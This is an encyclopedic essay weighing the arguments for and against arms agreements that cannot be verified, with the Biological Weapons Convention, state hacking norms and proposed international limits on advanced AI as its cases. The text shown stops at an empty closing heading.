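# Whether arms agreements that cannot be verified are worth having: biological weapons, cyber operations and AI

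## What an unverifiable arms agreement is

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states develop, build, keep or use. An agreement is *unverifiable* if no accepted procedure could show with confidence that a party is keeping it. Some agreements are backed by inspectors, cameras and exchanges of data, while others are little more than promises. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors, and neither do most of the promises governments have made to one another about state hacking and artificial intelligence. Diplomats and strategists have argued for decades over whether unverifiable agreements do any good, and proposals to limit advanced AI are now part of that debate.

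### Verification, intelligence, enforcement and legal force

Strictly, *verification* means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for judging whether parties keep an agreement, though people often use the word loosely for several things that can exist separately. Under some of the American–Soviet missile treaties, each side reported the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the other side checked the reports with satellites and with on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate.

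*National intelligence* is what a state learns about another state's conduct by its own means, without the other state's cooperation. *Enforcement* is any action that punishes a violator, from sanctions to retaliation in kind. An agreement has *legal force* if it is binding under international law; a promise between governments that is not legally binding is a *political commitment*. An agreement can have any one of these features without the others that people expect to come with it.

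The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was not legally binding, but it came with heavy inspection. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Sealed* that its designers made it a political agreement to avoid a ratification vote in the US Senate. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements on a 100-point scale, using factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. The Iran deal scored 48.82, while the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, scored 18.82. The team chose the weights itself, so the decimals mean little, but the gap between the two agreements is wide.

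The standard example of relying on intelligence without inspectors is the set of treaties on missiles and missile defence that Washington and Moscow signed in the 1970s. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that each side used its own intelligence collection to check the other. The treaties are not a perfect example, because some of them also protected this monitoring. Leklem and Maheshwari count ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar means of monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment, all in two-party treaties.

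Enforcement can work without inspectors. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to fear that Britain would reply in kind rather than to much concern for the legal prohibitions then in force. Neither side needed a verification procedure, because the bombing of a city was obvious. The restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

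The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear example of an agreement with legal force and very little else. It binds 187 parties but has no inspectorate, and penalties can come only through the Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Lamberth and Scharre think that an agreement's legal status has little bearing on its success, and they cite the First World War, when states used poison gas in breach of treaties. Their view is an interpretation of selected history rather than the result of a statistical test, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a binding agreement is effective.

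### Unverified and unverifiable

An agreement is *unverified* if the parties agreed no procedure for checking it. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 capped battleships and aircraft carriers but provided for no inspections. Compliance was still not very hard to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that warships had large guns, heavy armour and a construction process quite unlike that of merchant ships, so intelligence services could recognise them in the shipyard.

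A verified agreement can also become unverified. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) records that Russia announced it would stop taking part in the verification provisions of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia made this decision even though the missiles had not become any harder to count.

"Unverifiable" is a stronger claim and harder to pin down, because somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over inspections. Khrushchev had proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings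 from seismology. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavern. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces the work would leave, and the opponents chose the assumptions most helpful to the cheat. Calling an agreement unverifiable is therefore partly a claim about physics or biology and partly a view about how much risk to accept. People who dislike an agreement for other reasons have an incentive to demand a high standard of verification.

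### How many agreements have no oversight

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. Its staff released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 the centre invited more than 20 teams to work with the data online for two days. One of them, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements dating from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

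| Level | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism |
| None | No oversight of any kind |

The bottom level has the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

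The coding follows what an agreement provides for on paper. Tefera and colleagues define each level in a sentence or so and give no rule for borderline cases. They describe the top level as the work of an independent body, yet they list among its achievements the missile treaties of the 1970s, under which the superpowers monitored each other. Using the same database, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the states inspect each other under 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. "Verified" must therefore cover much more than inspection by neutral bodies. Counts of the agreements with such mechanisms also differ. Chennery and colleagues count 31 and Leklem and Maheshwari count 33, about a quarter of the total either way. The Biological Weapons Convention, the most famous unverifiable treaty, obliges its parties to consult one another, so by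 these definitions it belongs at least on the third level and is probably not among the 40%.

The count does not record cheating, so it cannot show whether any of this oversight worked, or whether states broke the unchecked agreements more often than the checked ones. It also puts agreements that needed no inspectors, like the one on battleships, in the same category as agreements that no inspector could have policed. And it counts agreements rather than weapons (a heading in the article mistakenly has "weapons"), so a minor accord between two neighbours counts as much as a treaty with 187 parties.

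Tefera and colleagues claim more than their figures show when they write that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse once trust fails. The INF Treaty, which put American inspectors at Votkinsk, had some of the most intrusive inspections in history and still ended in 2019. Sánchez García and colleagues did test the centre's data statistically, and found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that never ratify it. But that result concerns whether states join a treaty, not whether they comply with it.

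### Why some technologies resist inspection

Tefera and colleagues attribute the drought of the 2000s to politics, because inspection regimes need some trust between rivals while both feel exposed, and that moment had passed. The technology also matters. Nearly everything armies use is to some degree *dual use*, meaning the same equipment, knowledge or software serves peaceful and hostile ends. Vaynman and Volpe divide this idea into two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. *Integration* is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy.

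The two properties cause different problems. If military and civilian uses look alike, a state needs more monitoring to detect cheating. If the technology is in use everywhere, each inspection exposes more information unrelated to the agreement, such as the weaknesses of other weapons or a firm's trade secrets. States can usually manage one of these problems at a time. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs, but governments have let inspectors in because nuclear work is separate from the rest of the economy. Where both problems occur together, no government will permit an inspection thorough enough to establish whether it is complying. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

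Satellites can count missile silos because silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and it stands in a factory full of secrets unrelated to weapons. An intrusion tool (software for breaking into other people's computers) looks much the same whether a security tester or an attacker is using it, and it runs on networks that a country also uses for everything else. An AI model could sort medical records or pick targets, and an outsider would have to look inside it to know which. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

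Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as arms. Five fell in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement states reached on these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe regard as flawed because nobody could verify it. Five cases are not many, and they graded each technology by judgement, already knowing the outcomes. They don't claim that technology decides everything.

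Their history of rockets is more convincing than the tally because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets had moved their missiles into hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and stayed on well-known pads. American analysts could now tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides signed limits. An agreement that can't be verified in one decade may therefore become verifiable in the next, even without more goodwill between the rivals.

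Whether an agreement can be verified also depends on what it limits. A trained AI model is a file, which anyone can copy and hide. The cluster of thousands of chips used to train it is an industrial installation with a power supply and a cooling system. Daley places such clusters somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. They are visible enough, but one cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and the military. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with a technology rather than whether they possess it. Under such an agreement, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

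### Three groups of agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with weapons designed to deliver them. The test is purpose, so the same vial can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent these activities on its own territory. Article V commits parties to consult and cooperate on any problem, and Article VI lets a party that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, last reviewed in August 2024, the Council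 had never used that power. An attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

There is no comparable treaty on state hacking, only political commitments. Governments have promised, for instance, not to damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime and not to steal trade secrets to benefit their own companies. These are the kind of rules about behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend for the dead zone. A victim may well notice the break-in, but then has to work out who did it.

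The AI group is the newest and most varied. It includes declarations governments have already made, such as those of the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024, neither of which is binding. It also includes proposals that no government has adopted. Daley, for example, sketches an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and open it to monitoring.

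Defenders of such pledges say they build shared expectations of restraint, disgrace violators and reassure states that would rather not arm. Critics argue that they constrain honest states, give cover to those that cheat and make governments less vigilant.

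## The case that pledges without inspection are worth having

Supporters of uninspected agreements argue that fear of inspectors is only one of many reasons governments avoid a forbidden weapon. Governments also care what other states think, what their rivals are doing, what their own laws allow and whether somebody will accuse them in public. A promise can strengthen each of these other reasons even if nobody can check it, though supporters rarely claim that it can replace inspection.

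This argument rests on a general view of how states treat their commitments, best known from *The New Sovereignty* (1995) by the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They argued that most states comply with most of their treaties most of the time. In their view, governments seldom sign treaties that run against their interests, and officials then follow the rules out of routine because deciding each time whether to obey takes effort. They attributed violations more often to vague wording, lack of money or skill, and changed circumstances than to deliberate cheating.

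This gives only limited support to the defenders of unverifiable agreements. Chayes and Chayes wanted to keep states in line through reporting, open information and persistent questioning, but under an unverifiable agreement states have little reliable information about each other's compliance. A high average rate of compliance could also hide cheating in the few cases where the weapon matters, or show only that treaties attract states already willing to comply. Supporters therefore have to explain how a promise changes what a government does. They offer five mechanisms, which depend on different conditions.

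### Norm and stigma

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and *stigma* is the loss of standing a state suffers for having or using a condemned weapon. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore, 2017) identifies four ingredients of a norm: a group it applies to, a behaviour, a basis for judging that behaviour right or wrong, and an expectation shared by the group's members. Negotiators can write the first three into an agreement, but the shared expectation usually takes longer because it exists only once members believe that the others hold it too.

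Hollis and Finnemore describe how this tends to happen. Campaigners for a rule present the problem in a way that makes the rule look like the obvious answer, and they find an organisation to work through, often the United Nations. Progress is slow at first, but if enough states sign up, the rest may follow quickly, some because of rewards or threats and others because they are persuaded or want to fit in.

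Hollis and Finnemore's cyber example is the rule against stealing trade secrets to help one's own companies. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for this kind of hacking. Hollis and Finnemore think it did so partly to keep the practice from becoming accepted as normal. China accepted the rule in September 2015, Britain reached a similar understanding with China the next month, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed it in November. These commitments came quickly, but they show only that governments accepted the wording, and experts were already disagreeing about whether China meant it. Hollis and Finnemore admit that social science is poor at predicting when a norm will catch on, so their account explains past successes better than it predicts new ones.

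Poison gas provides better evidence that stigma can restrain armies. *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, traces the ban to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where delegates outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet built such a shell, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Afterwards the chemical industry and the military gas services, especially in America and Britain, exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. This frightened the public so much that it revived the campaign for a ban.

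At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American Secretary of State pushed through a complete ban on the first use of gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Delegates found these bans easy to accept because they seemed only to repeat the 1899 Hague ban on gas shells. On this account, the Hague pledge made a later and more durable rule possible, even though its signatories had thought it trivial and then broke it.

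Price and Tannenwald argue that the rule against gas restrained armies even when they had no reason to fear retaliation. Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other in battle in the Second World War. But the United States also held back against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, where, in their view, gas would have worked very well and there was no threat of retaliation in kind. They cite Korea, Vietnam and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria as further cases. They also ask why generals should have feared gas more than firebombing, which they used freely. Their answer is that decades of condemnation had set gas apart, and that armies that regarded it as illegitimate had not prepared to use it.

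In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme, Price argues that users of gas who would not acknowledge what they had done helped to confirm that gas was abnormal. In the 1920s an American senator could openly argue that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq, by contrast, used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, and even then claimed to support the general prohibition.

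A government's denial shows that it expects disapproval, but not that disapproval stops anyone. Iraq, for example, used gas and denied it. The stigma has also been selective. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and justified it by calling them uncivilised, an excuse it could hardly have used about a European enemy.

Lamberth and Scharre's more sceptical explanation is that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. They point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet states have kept them because they are so useful. Price and Tannenwald answer that military staffs have often judged gas to be useful. Both points can be true, because gas would have helped in some battles but decided few wars. The stigma therefore did not have to overcome a very strong temptation to use it.

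Nuclear weapons are a harder test. Tannenwald (2005) writes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that senior American officials in the 1950s expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary battlefield equipment. The United States opposed any ban on using them. Pressure for a ban came from peace movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, a UN commission developed the category of "weapons of mass destruction", which grouped atomic bombs with chemical and biological weapons. Later agreements gradually added nuclear-free zones and promises by the nuclear powers not to use the bomb against non-nuclear states that had joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that each one created another forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb.

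Fear of nuclear retaliation surely explains much of the restraint since then. Tannenwald replies that an early form of the taboo existed before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. But no general treaty banned nuclear use in that period, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the one that took effect in 2021. If a taboo can grow without a comprehensive ban, signing one can at most speed its growth.

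A larger problem with applying this evidence to unverifiable agreements is that nearly all of it concerns the *use* of weapons. Using gas or an atomic bomb leaves victims whom other people can find, but a laboratory that secretly develops a pathogen may leave nothing for outsiders to see. If a government fears only the disgrace of being caught, stigma gives it a reason to hide the programme as well as to end it.

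### Reassurance

Some governments would rather not have a weapon, but are afraid of being the only ones without it. A pledge can be useful to them even if it carries no stigma. The classic statement of this idea is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon summarises their view that arms control can reassure a country's rivals that it will return any restraint they show. They counted unilateral steps and unspoken understandings as arms control, along with treaties.

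None of this requires the two sides to like each other. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemy. For example, if both sides make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, neither has to strike early for fear of losing them. A government can pursue this sort of cooperation for selfish reasons, as part of its defence policy.

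Suppose two governments have the same preferences about a weapon. Each would most like neither side to have it, followed by having it alone, both sides having it, and only the other side having it. Each will abstain if it thinks the other probably will, and arm if it fears the other won't, so both could end up with weapons that neither wanted. A pledge can help because it gives each side some reason to expect restraint from the other. It also settles what counts as restraint, including which weapons are covered and from what date.

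Governments can sometimes agree on restraint without words. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) defines tacit bargaining as trying to change another state's choices through one's own behaviour when the result depends on both sides acting voluntarily. An army that holds back its poison gas in the hope that the enemy will do the same is bargaining in this way. The enemy may misread the signal, and an explicit promise reduces that risk.

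The Geneva Protocol illustrates this. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying it that it would no longer bind them if another country failed to comply. This condition made clear that each country would abstain only as long as the others did, though it can look like a loophole. In the Second World War, the two sides also warned each other that they would retaliate with gas if attacked with it.

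This mechanism has some statistical support. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied how well states obeyed the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that treaties often helped enemies coordinate their restraint, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Morrow's result depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing, which is fairly easy on a battlefield and much harder when the weapon is in a laboratory or on a server. The mechanism also fails if a government would most like to be the only one armed, because it would sign the pledge anyway and the other side learns very little from its signature. Supporters and critics therefore disagree partly about how many governments are reluctant to arm and how many are pretending to be.

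### Law, money and people at home

A treaty can also change what is legal and normal inside the state that signs it. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit at home the activities it bans. Britain did this through the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which made those activities crimes with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The United States did not enact its Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 until May 1990, some fifteen years after the convention entered into force. That act also allows a life sentence.

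If a minister in one of these countries decided to restart a weapons programme in secret, a microbiologist who joined it would be committing a serious crime. If asked, she could refuse and point to the law, or go to the police, a legislator or a newspaper. The finance ministry couldn't put the programme in the published budget, so more people would have to be let into the secret to disguise the spending. The armed forces couldn't openly write doctrine for a weapon the country had renounced, or train large numbers of troops to use it. The minister might still succeed, but the programme would be smaller, slower and more likely to leak than without the treaty.

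Price and Tannenwald's history supports the argument about doctrine. The armies of the Second World War were poorly prepared for gas warfare, and legal and moral opposition had helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon. A general with few stocks of gas and no troops trained to use it is less likely to ask for permission to use it, even if he has no moral objection.

The statutes themselves are weaker evidence. In England and Wales, nobody can be prosecuted under the British act without the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government. The first people convicted under the American act, in 1995, belonged to an anti-government group in Minnesota that had made the poison ricin. The law can therefore catch private citizens, but whether it would stop a government probably depends on the country. Independent courts, a free press and a legislature that examines spending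 all make the mechanism stronger. The Soviet Union had none of these, and it found plenty of scientists for a secret biological programme after it signed the convention.

### A standard to accuse by

Without an agreed rule, a state that complains about a rival has to persuade others both that the rival did something and that it was wrong. If the rival has already promised not to do it, the state only has to persuade them that it happened. Other governments can then join the complaint without seeming merely to take sides, because they are defending a rule that the accused state accepted.

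The American indictments of 2014 are an example of accusations made without such a rule. China rejected the charges and pointed to leaked documents about American spying on the Chinese company Huawei. The United States considered spying for national security different from stealing secrets for commercial gain, but China did not accept that distinction, even on paper, until September 2015.

Even an insincere promise can be useful to critics. Hollis and Finnemore cite the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments it had little intention of keeping. Campaigners set up Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, and used the commitments to press for change. Soviet leaders had to either act more in line with them or face charges of hypocrisy. The accords dealt with human rights rather than weapons, though, and the people whose rights were at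 stake could report abuses themselves.

Syria is the most striking case involving weapons. In August 2013 a large chemical attack killed many civilians near Damascus. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the civil war had not moved outside governments to act, but the use of gas did. Barack Obama, who was then considering air strikes, said that "the world set a red line." Price thinks there is a lot of truth in this, although it plays down Obama's own part. Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol, which has no inspectors, but not the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which does. Within weeks it agreed to join the Convention and give up its declared stockpile.

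That October, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo, since both sides in the war denied responsibility and governments condemned the weapon itself. That now looks too optimistic, because international investigators concluded that the Syrian government used the nerve agent sarin again in April 2017. A shared standard had helped to produce a coalition that helped to remove much of the arsenal, but the attacks continued.

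The accusers in Syria also had bodies, video and soil samples. A standard makes it easier to agree that an act is forbidden, but it doesn't provide evidence that the act happened. In cyberspace, getting that evidence is often harder than agreeing on what is forbidden, because attackers can disguise an operation as somebody else's and a guilty government can always claim it was framed.

### A first step toward stronger rules

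A weak agreement may also lead to a stronger one. It gives diplomats a text to amend and a series of meetings at which to propose changes, and it creates a group of officials and campaigners who know the subject. It also makes the gaps easier to see. Once states have agreed that a weapon is unacceptable, they find it awkward to explain why they should remain free to stockpile it.

The rules on chemical and biological weapons developed more or less in this way. Nonproliferation E-Learning's *The Norm against Biological Weapons* explains that the Geneva Protocol banned the use of these weapons but left states free to develop, produce and store them. More and more governments came to see this as inadequate, which led to the 1972 convention banning all three activities for biological weapons. A similar treaty on chemical weapons took another two decades, but it included inspections.

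The chemical treaty came 94 years after the Hague declaration, with two world wars in between. By then the Cold War had ended and other things had changed, so the early pledges were at most one cause among several. Attempts to add inspections to the 1972 biological weapons convention have failed so far, which suggests that a pledge without inspection may not lead to a treaty with it. A benefit that takes decades to arrive may also be of little use for a technology that changes as fast as software.

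### A test: landmines and cluster munitions

If stigma is as powerful as its advocates believe, its effects should be visible in the two treaties whose founders relied on it most openly. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which lie unexploded and kill people later. According to Lamberth and Scharre, neither treaty requires formal inspections, although parties must be open about destroying their stocks. Both are simple bans with few exceptions, which Lamberth and Scharre think makes it easier to stigmatise a weapon.

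The campaign against mines followed the steps that Hollis and Finnemore describe. Armies regarded mines as ordinary defensive equipment. Campaigners presented them as weapons that harmed soldiers and children alike and stayed deadly for years after a war. They used photographs of injured children, enlisted Diana, Princess of Wales, and won over the Canadian government, which became a leading supporter of the treaty.

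A group of states took the issue of cluster munitions out of a UN forum where any one country could block a decision and started their own talks, the Oslo Process. Tefera and colleagues explain that these states agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and brought in campaign groups. They count 111 signatories and say that the norm has damaged the reputations of those who use the weapons, but they do not measure the damage.

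The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. The United States began supplying some of Ukraine's in July 2023. American officials announced that Ukraine had promised in writing not to use them in towns and to record where it fired them. The stigma didn't stop the shipment, but it did make a government outside the treaty explain its decision.

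In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. The same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended the frontier. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member, gave similar reasons and joined them. All five were out by February 2026. Ukraine, which could not legally complete a withdrawal during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty.

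Supporters of the treaties reasonably reply that more than 150 states are still in the mine treaty, and that those that left did so because of a neighbour that had never joined. On this view, the treaty could not reassure Finland because Russia had made no matching promise. The departing governments still regarded mines as harmful, and said they would go on respecting the laws of war and protecting civilians.

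The way the five governments left is also good evidence that pledges affect what democracies do. With no inspectors to catch them, they could have tried to build up secret stocks of mines. Instead they held public debates, passed the necessary laws and gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. Until they openly withdrew, a promise that nobody formally checked had bound them. The withdrawals are less encouraging about stigma, which gave way in several countries within a year once their governments thought they might need the weapon.

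The mine treaty had also put Finland at a disadvantage to Russia. After joining in 2012, Finland destroyed about a million mines, while Russia kept its own.

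## The case that they are worse than no agreement

Critics say that unverifiable agreements are useless, because governments behave just as they would have without them, or that they are harmful, because they leave honest signatories worse off than if nobody had signed. People often conflate the two complaints, but the difference matters because a harmful agreement could lead a country to lose a war, while a useless one only wastes some diplomats' time. Most of the academic research supports only the milder complaint. The harsher one comes mainly from strategists, officials and politicians, and rests on reasoning and a fairly small number of cases.

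### Promises that ask for little

Chayes and Chayes found that most states keep most of their treaties. In a well-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They explained why with a story about a school board member who has supported cuts to music, and whose district's orchestras now rehearse 75% less. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may simply have moved to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

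Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% if left alone. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. The threat of a return to high tariffs for some time deters cheating. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if this punishment lasts two rounds, but even the threat of never cooperating again can sustain a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the reasoning is general. As a treaty becomes more demanding, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so the penalty has to grow too. If nobody can check a treaty, the expected penalty is usually small, so the treaty is likely to be either shallow or broken.

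Their main example from arms control is the SALT II agreement of 1979, which limited American and Soviet missiles and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The Biological Weapons Convention fits their argument even better. McCauley and Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, note that President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and that the Pentagon began destroying its stocks in May 1971, almost a year before the convention opened for signature. The convention therefore required little of the United States and much more of the Soviet Union, which violated it.

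Downs and colleagues say there is nothing inherently wrong with shallow treaties, and they don't claim that such treaties do damage. A promise that is easy for a government to keep at first can also become hard to keep later, as Finland and its neighbours found with the mine treaty.

A treaty's depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. The agreements at the end of the Cold War made large cuts with little provision for punishing violators, which looks like evidence against Downs and colleagues. They reply that these cuts may be less impressive than they seem, since the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. They may be right, but a theory that can explain away deep treaties this way is hard to test.

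### Promises that only the willing make

A related criticism concerns who signs. Suppose a hundred states could build some weapon. Sixty have no use for it and will never build it. The other forty want it, and twenty of them will build it whatever they have signed. Somebody then proposes a treaty that has no effect on any state's behaviour. All sixty uninterested states join, and so do ten of the interested ones, perhaps to please an ally.

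| | States | States that build the weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, uninterested | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Signed, interested | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All signatories | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| Did not sign, all interested | 30 | 15 | 50% |

Comparing signatories with non-signatories makes the treaty appear to have cut the rate of weapon-building from 50% to 7%, even though it had no effect. Statisticians call this *selection*. Comparing only states that were interested in the weapon, signatories and non-signatories alike, would avoid the mistake, but in practice nobody has a reliable list of governments that secretly want one.

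*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) tried to measure selection in a non-arms treaty with good records. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein used the same records, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, and found that most of the improvement came before countries signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. She then used a statistical model to allow for motives that researchers can't observe, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and estimated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect,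 depending on how recently a country had last imposed restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed this. They reran von Stein's model without its allowance for selection and found that selection explained only about a quarter of the effect in the two cases that mattered most. Much of the remaining gap between her results and those of the original study came from other changes she had made, such as how she handled the passage of time. They then matched countries that had signed with similar countries that hadn't, and got an effect close to the original one. But matching can pair countries only on characteristics that researchers have measured, and von Stein was worried about unmeasured ones.

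Their more important point is that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them. In the example above, suppose that signing persuades three of the five cheats to stop cheating. The crude comparison still exaggerates the treaty's effect, but the rate among interested signatories has fallen from 50% to 20%. Evidence of selection therefore shows that the benefit is smaller than it looks, but doesn't show that it is zero.

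The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has inspectors and half a century of history, yet CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect that reached varying results. An agreement whose violations mostly stay secret is probably even harder to study.

Von Stein's argument about screening weakens the case for unverifiable pledges more than the numbers do. She thinks Article VIII was useful because the Fund's staff generally discouraged a country from signing until it had removed its restrictions, so investors could take a signature as a sign that the country was serious. Nobody inspects a state's laboratories before it joins the Biological Weapons Convention, so joining is much weaker evidence that the state is serious.

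### A bargain that rivals may not want

Jack Goldsmith, an American legal scholar, doubted in 2011 that the great powers could reach a serious cyber treaty. His paper *Cybersecurity Treaties* criticized a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to ban cyber attacks on civilian targets but allow spying and attacks on military targets. The ban would have suited the United States, which had vulnerable private networks and powerful military hackers. China had better-protected civilian networks and was planting malicious software in American infrastructure to make up for its weaker conventional forces. Under the ban, China would have given up a useful threat in return for protection it needed less than the United States did.

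Verification was only one of Goldsmith's three obstacles. The United States would also have had to offer something its rivals wanted, such as limits on its own spying or on activists who help people evade censorship, and he saw no sign that it would. The third obstacle was vague terms. If two states promise to avoid "hostile activity" without defining it, each could see everything the other does and still disagree about whether it has cheated. He cited the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which had reached agreement through loose definitions and many national exceptions, and which few states had ratified at the time. More than 70 states have now joined the convention, which weakens his example.

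These are reasons to expect no agreement or an empty one, rather than a harmful one. Goldsmith also predicted that the United States would gain nothing in return for renouncing things it was already known not to do. But China accepted the rule against stealing trade secrets in 2015, although the United States gave up only something it said it had never done. Goldsmith could still have reasonably asked what the exchange was worth.

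### When only the honest side obeys

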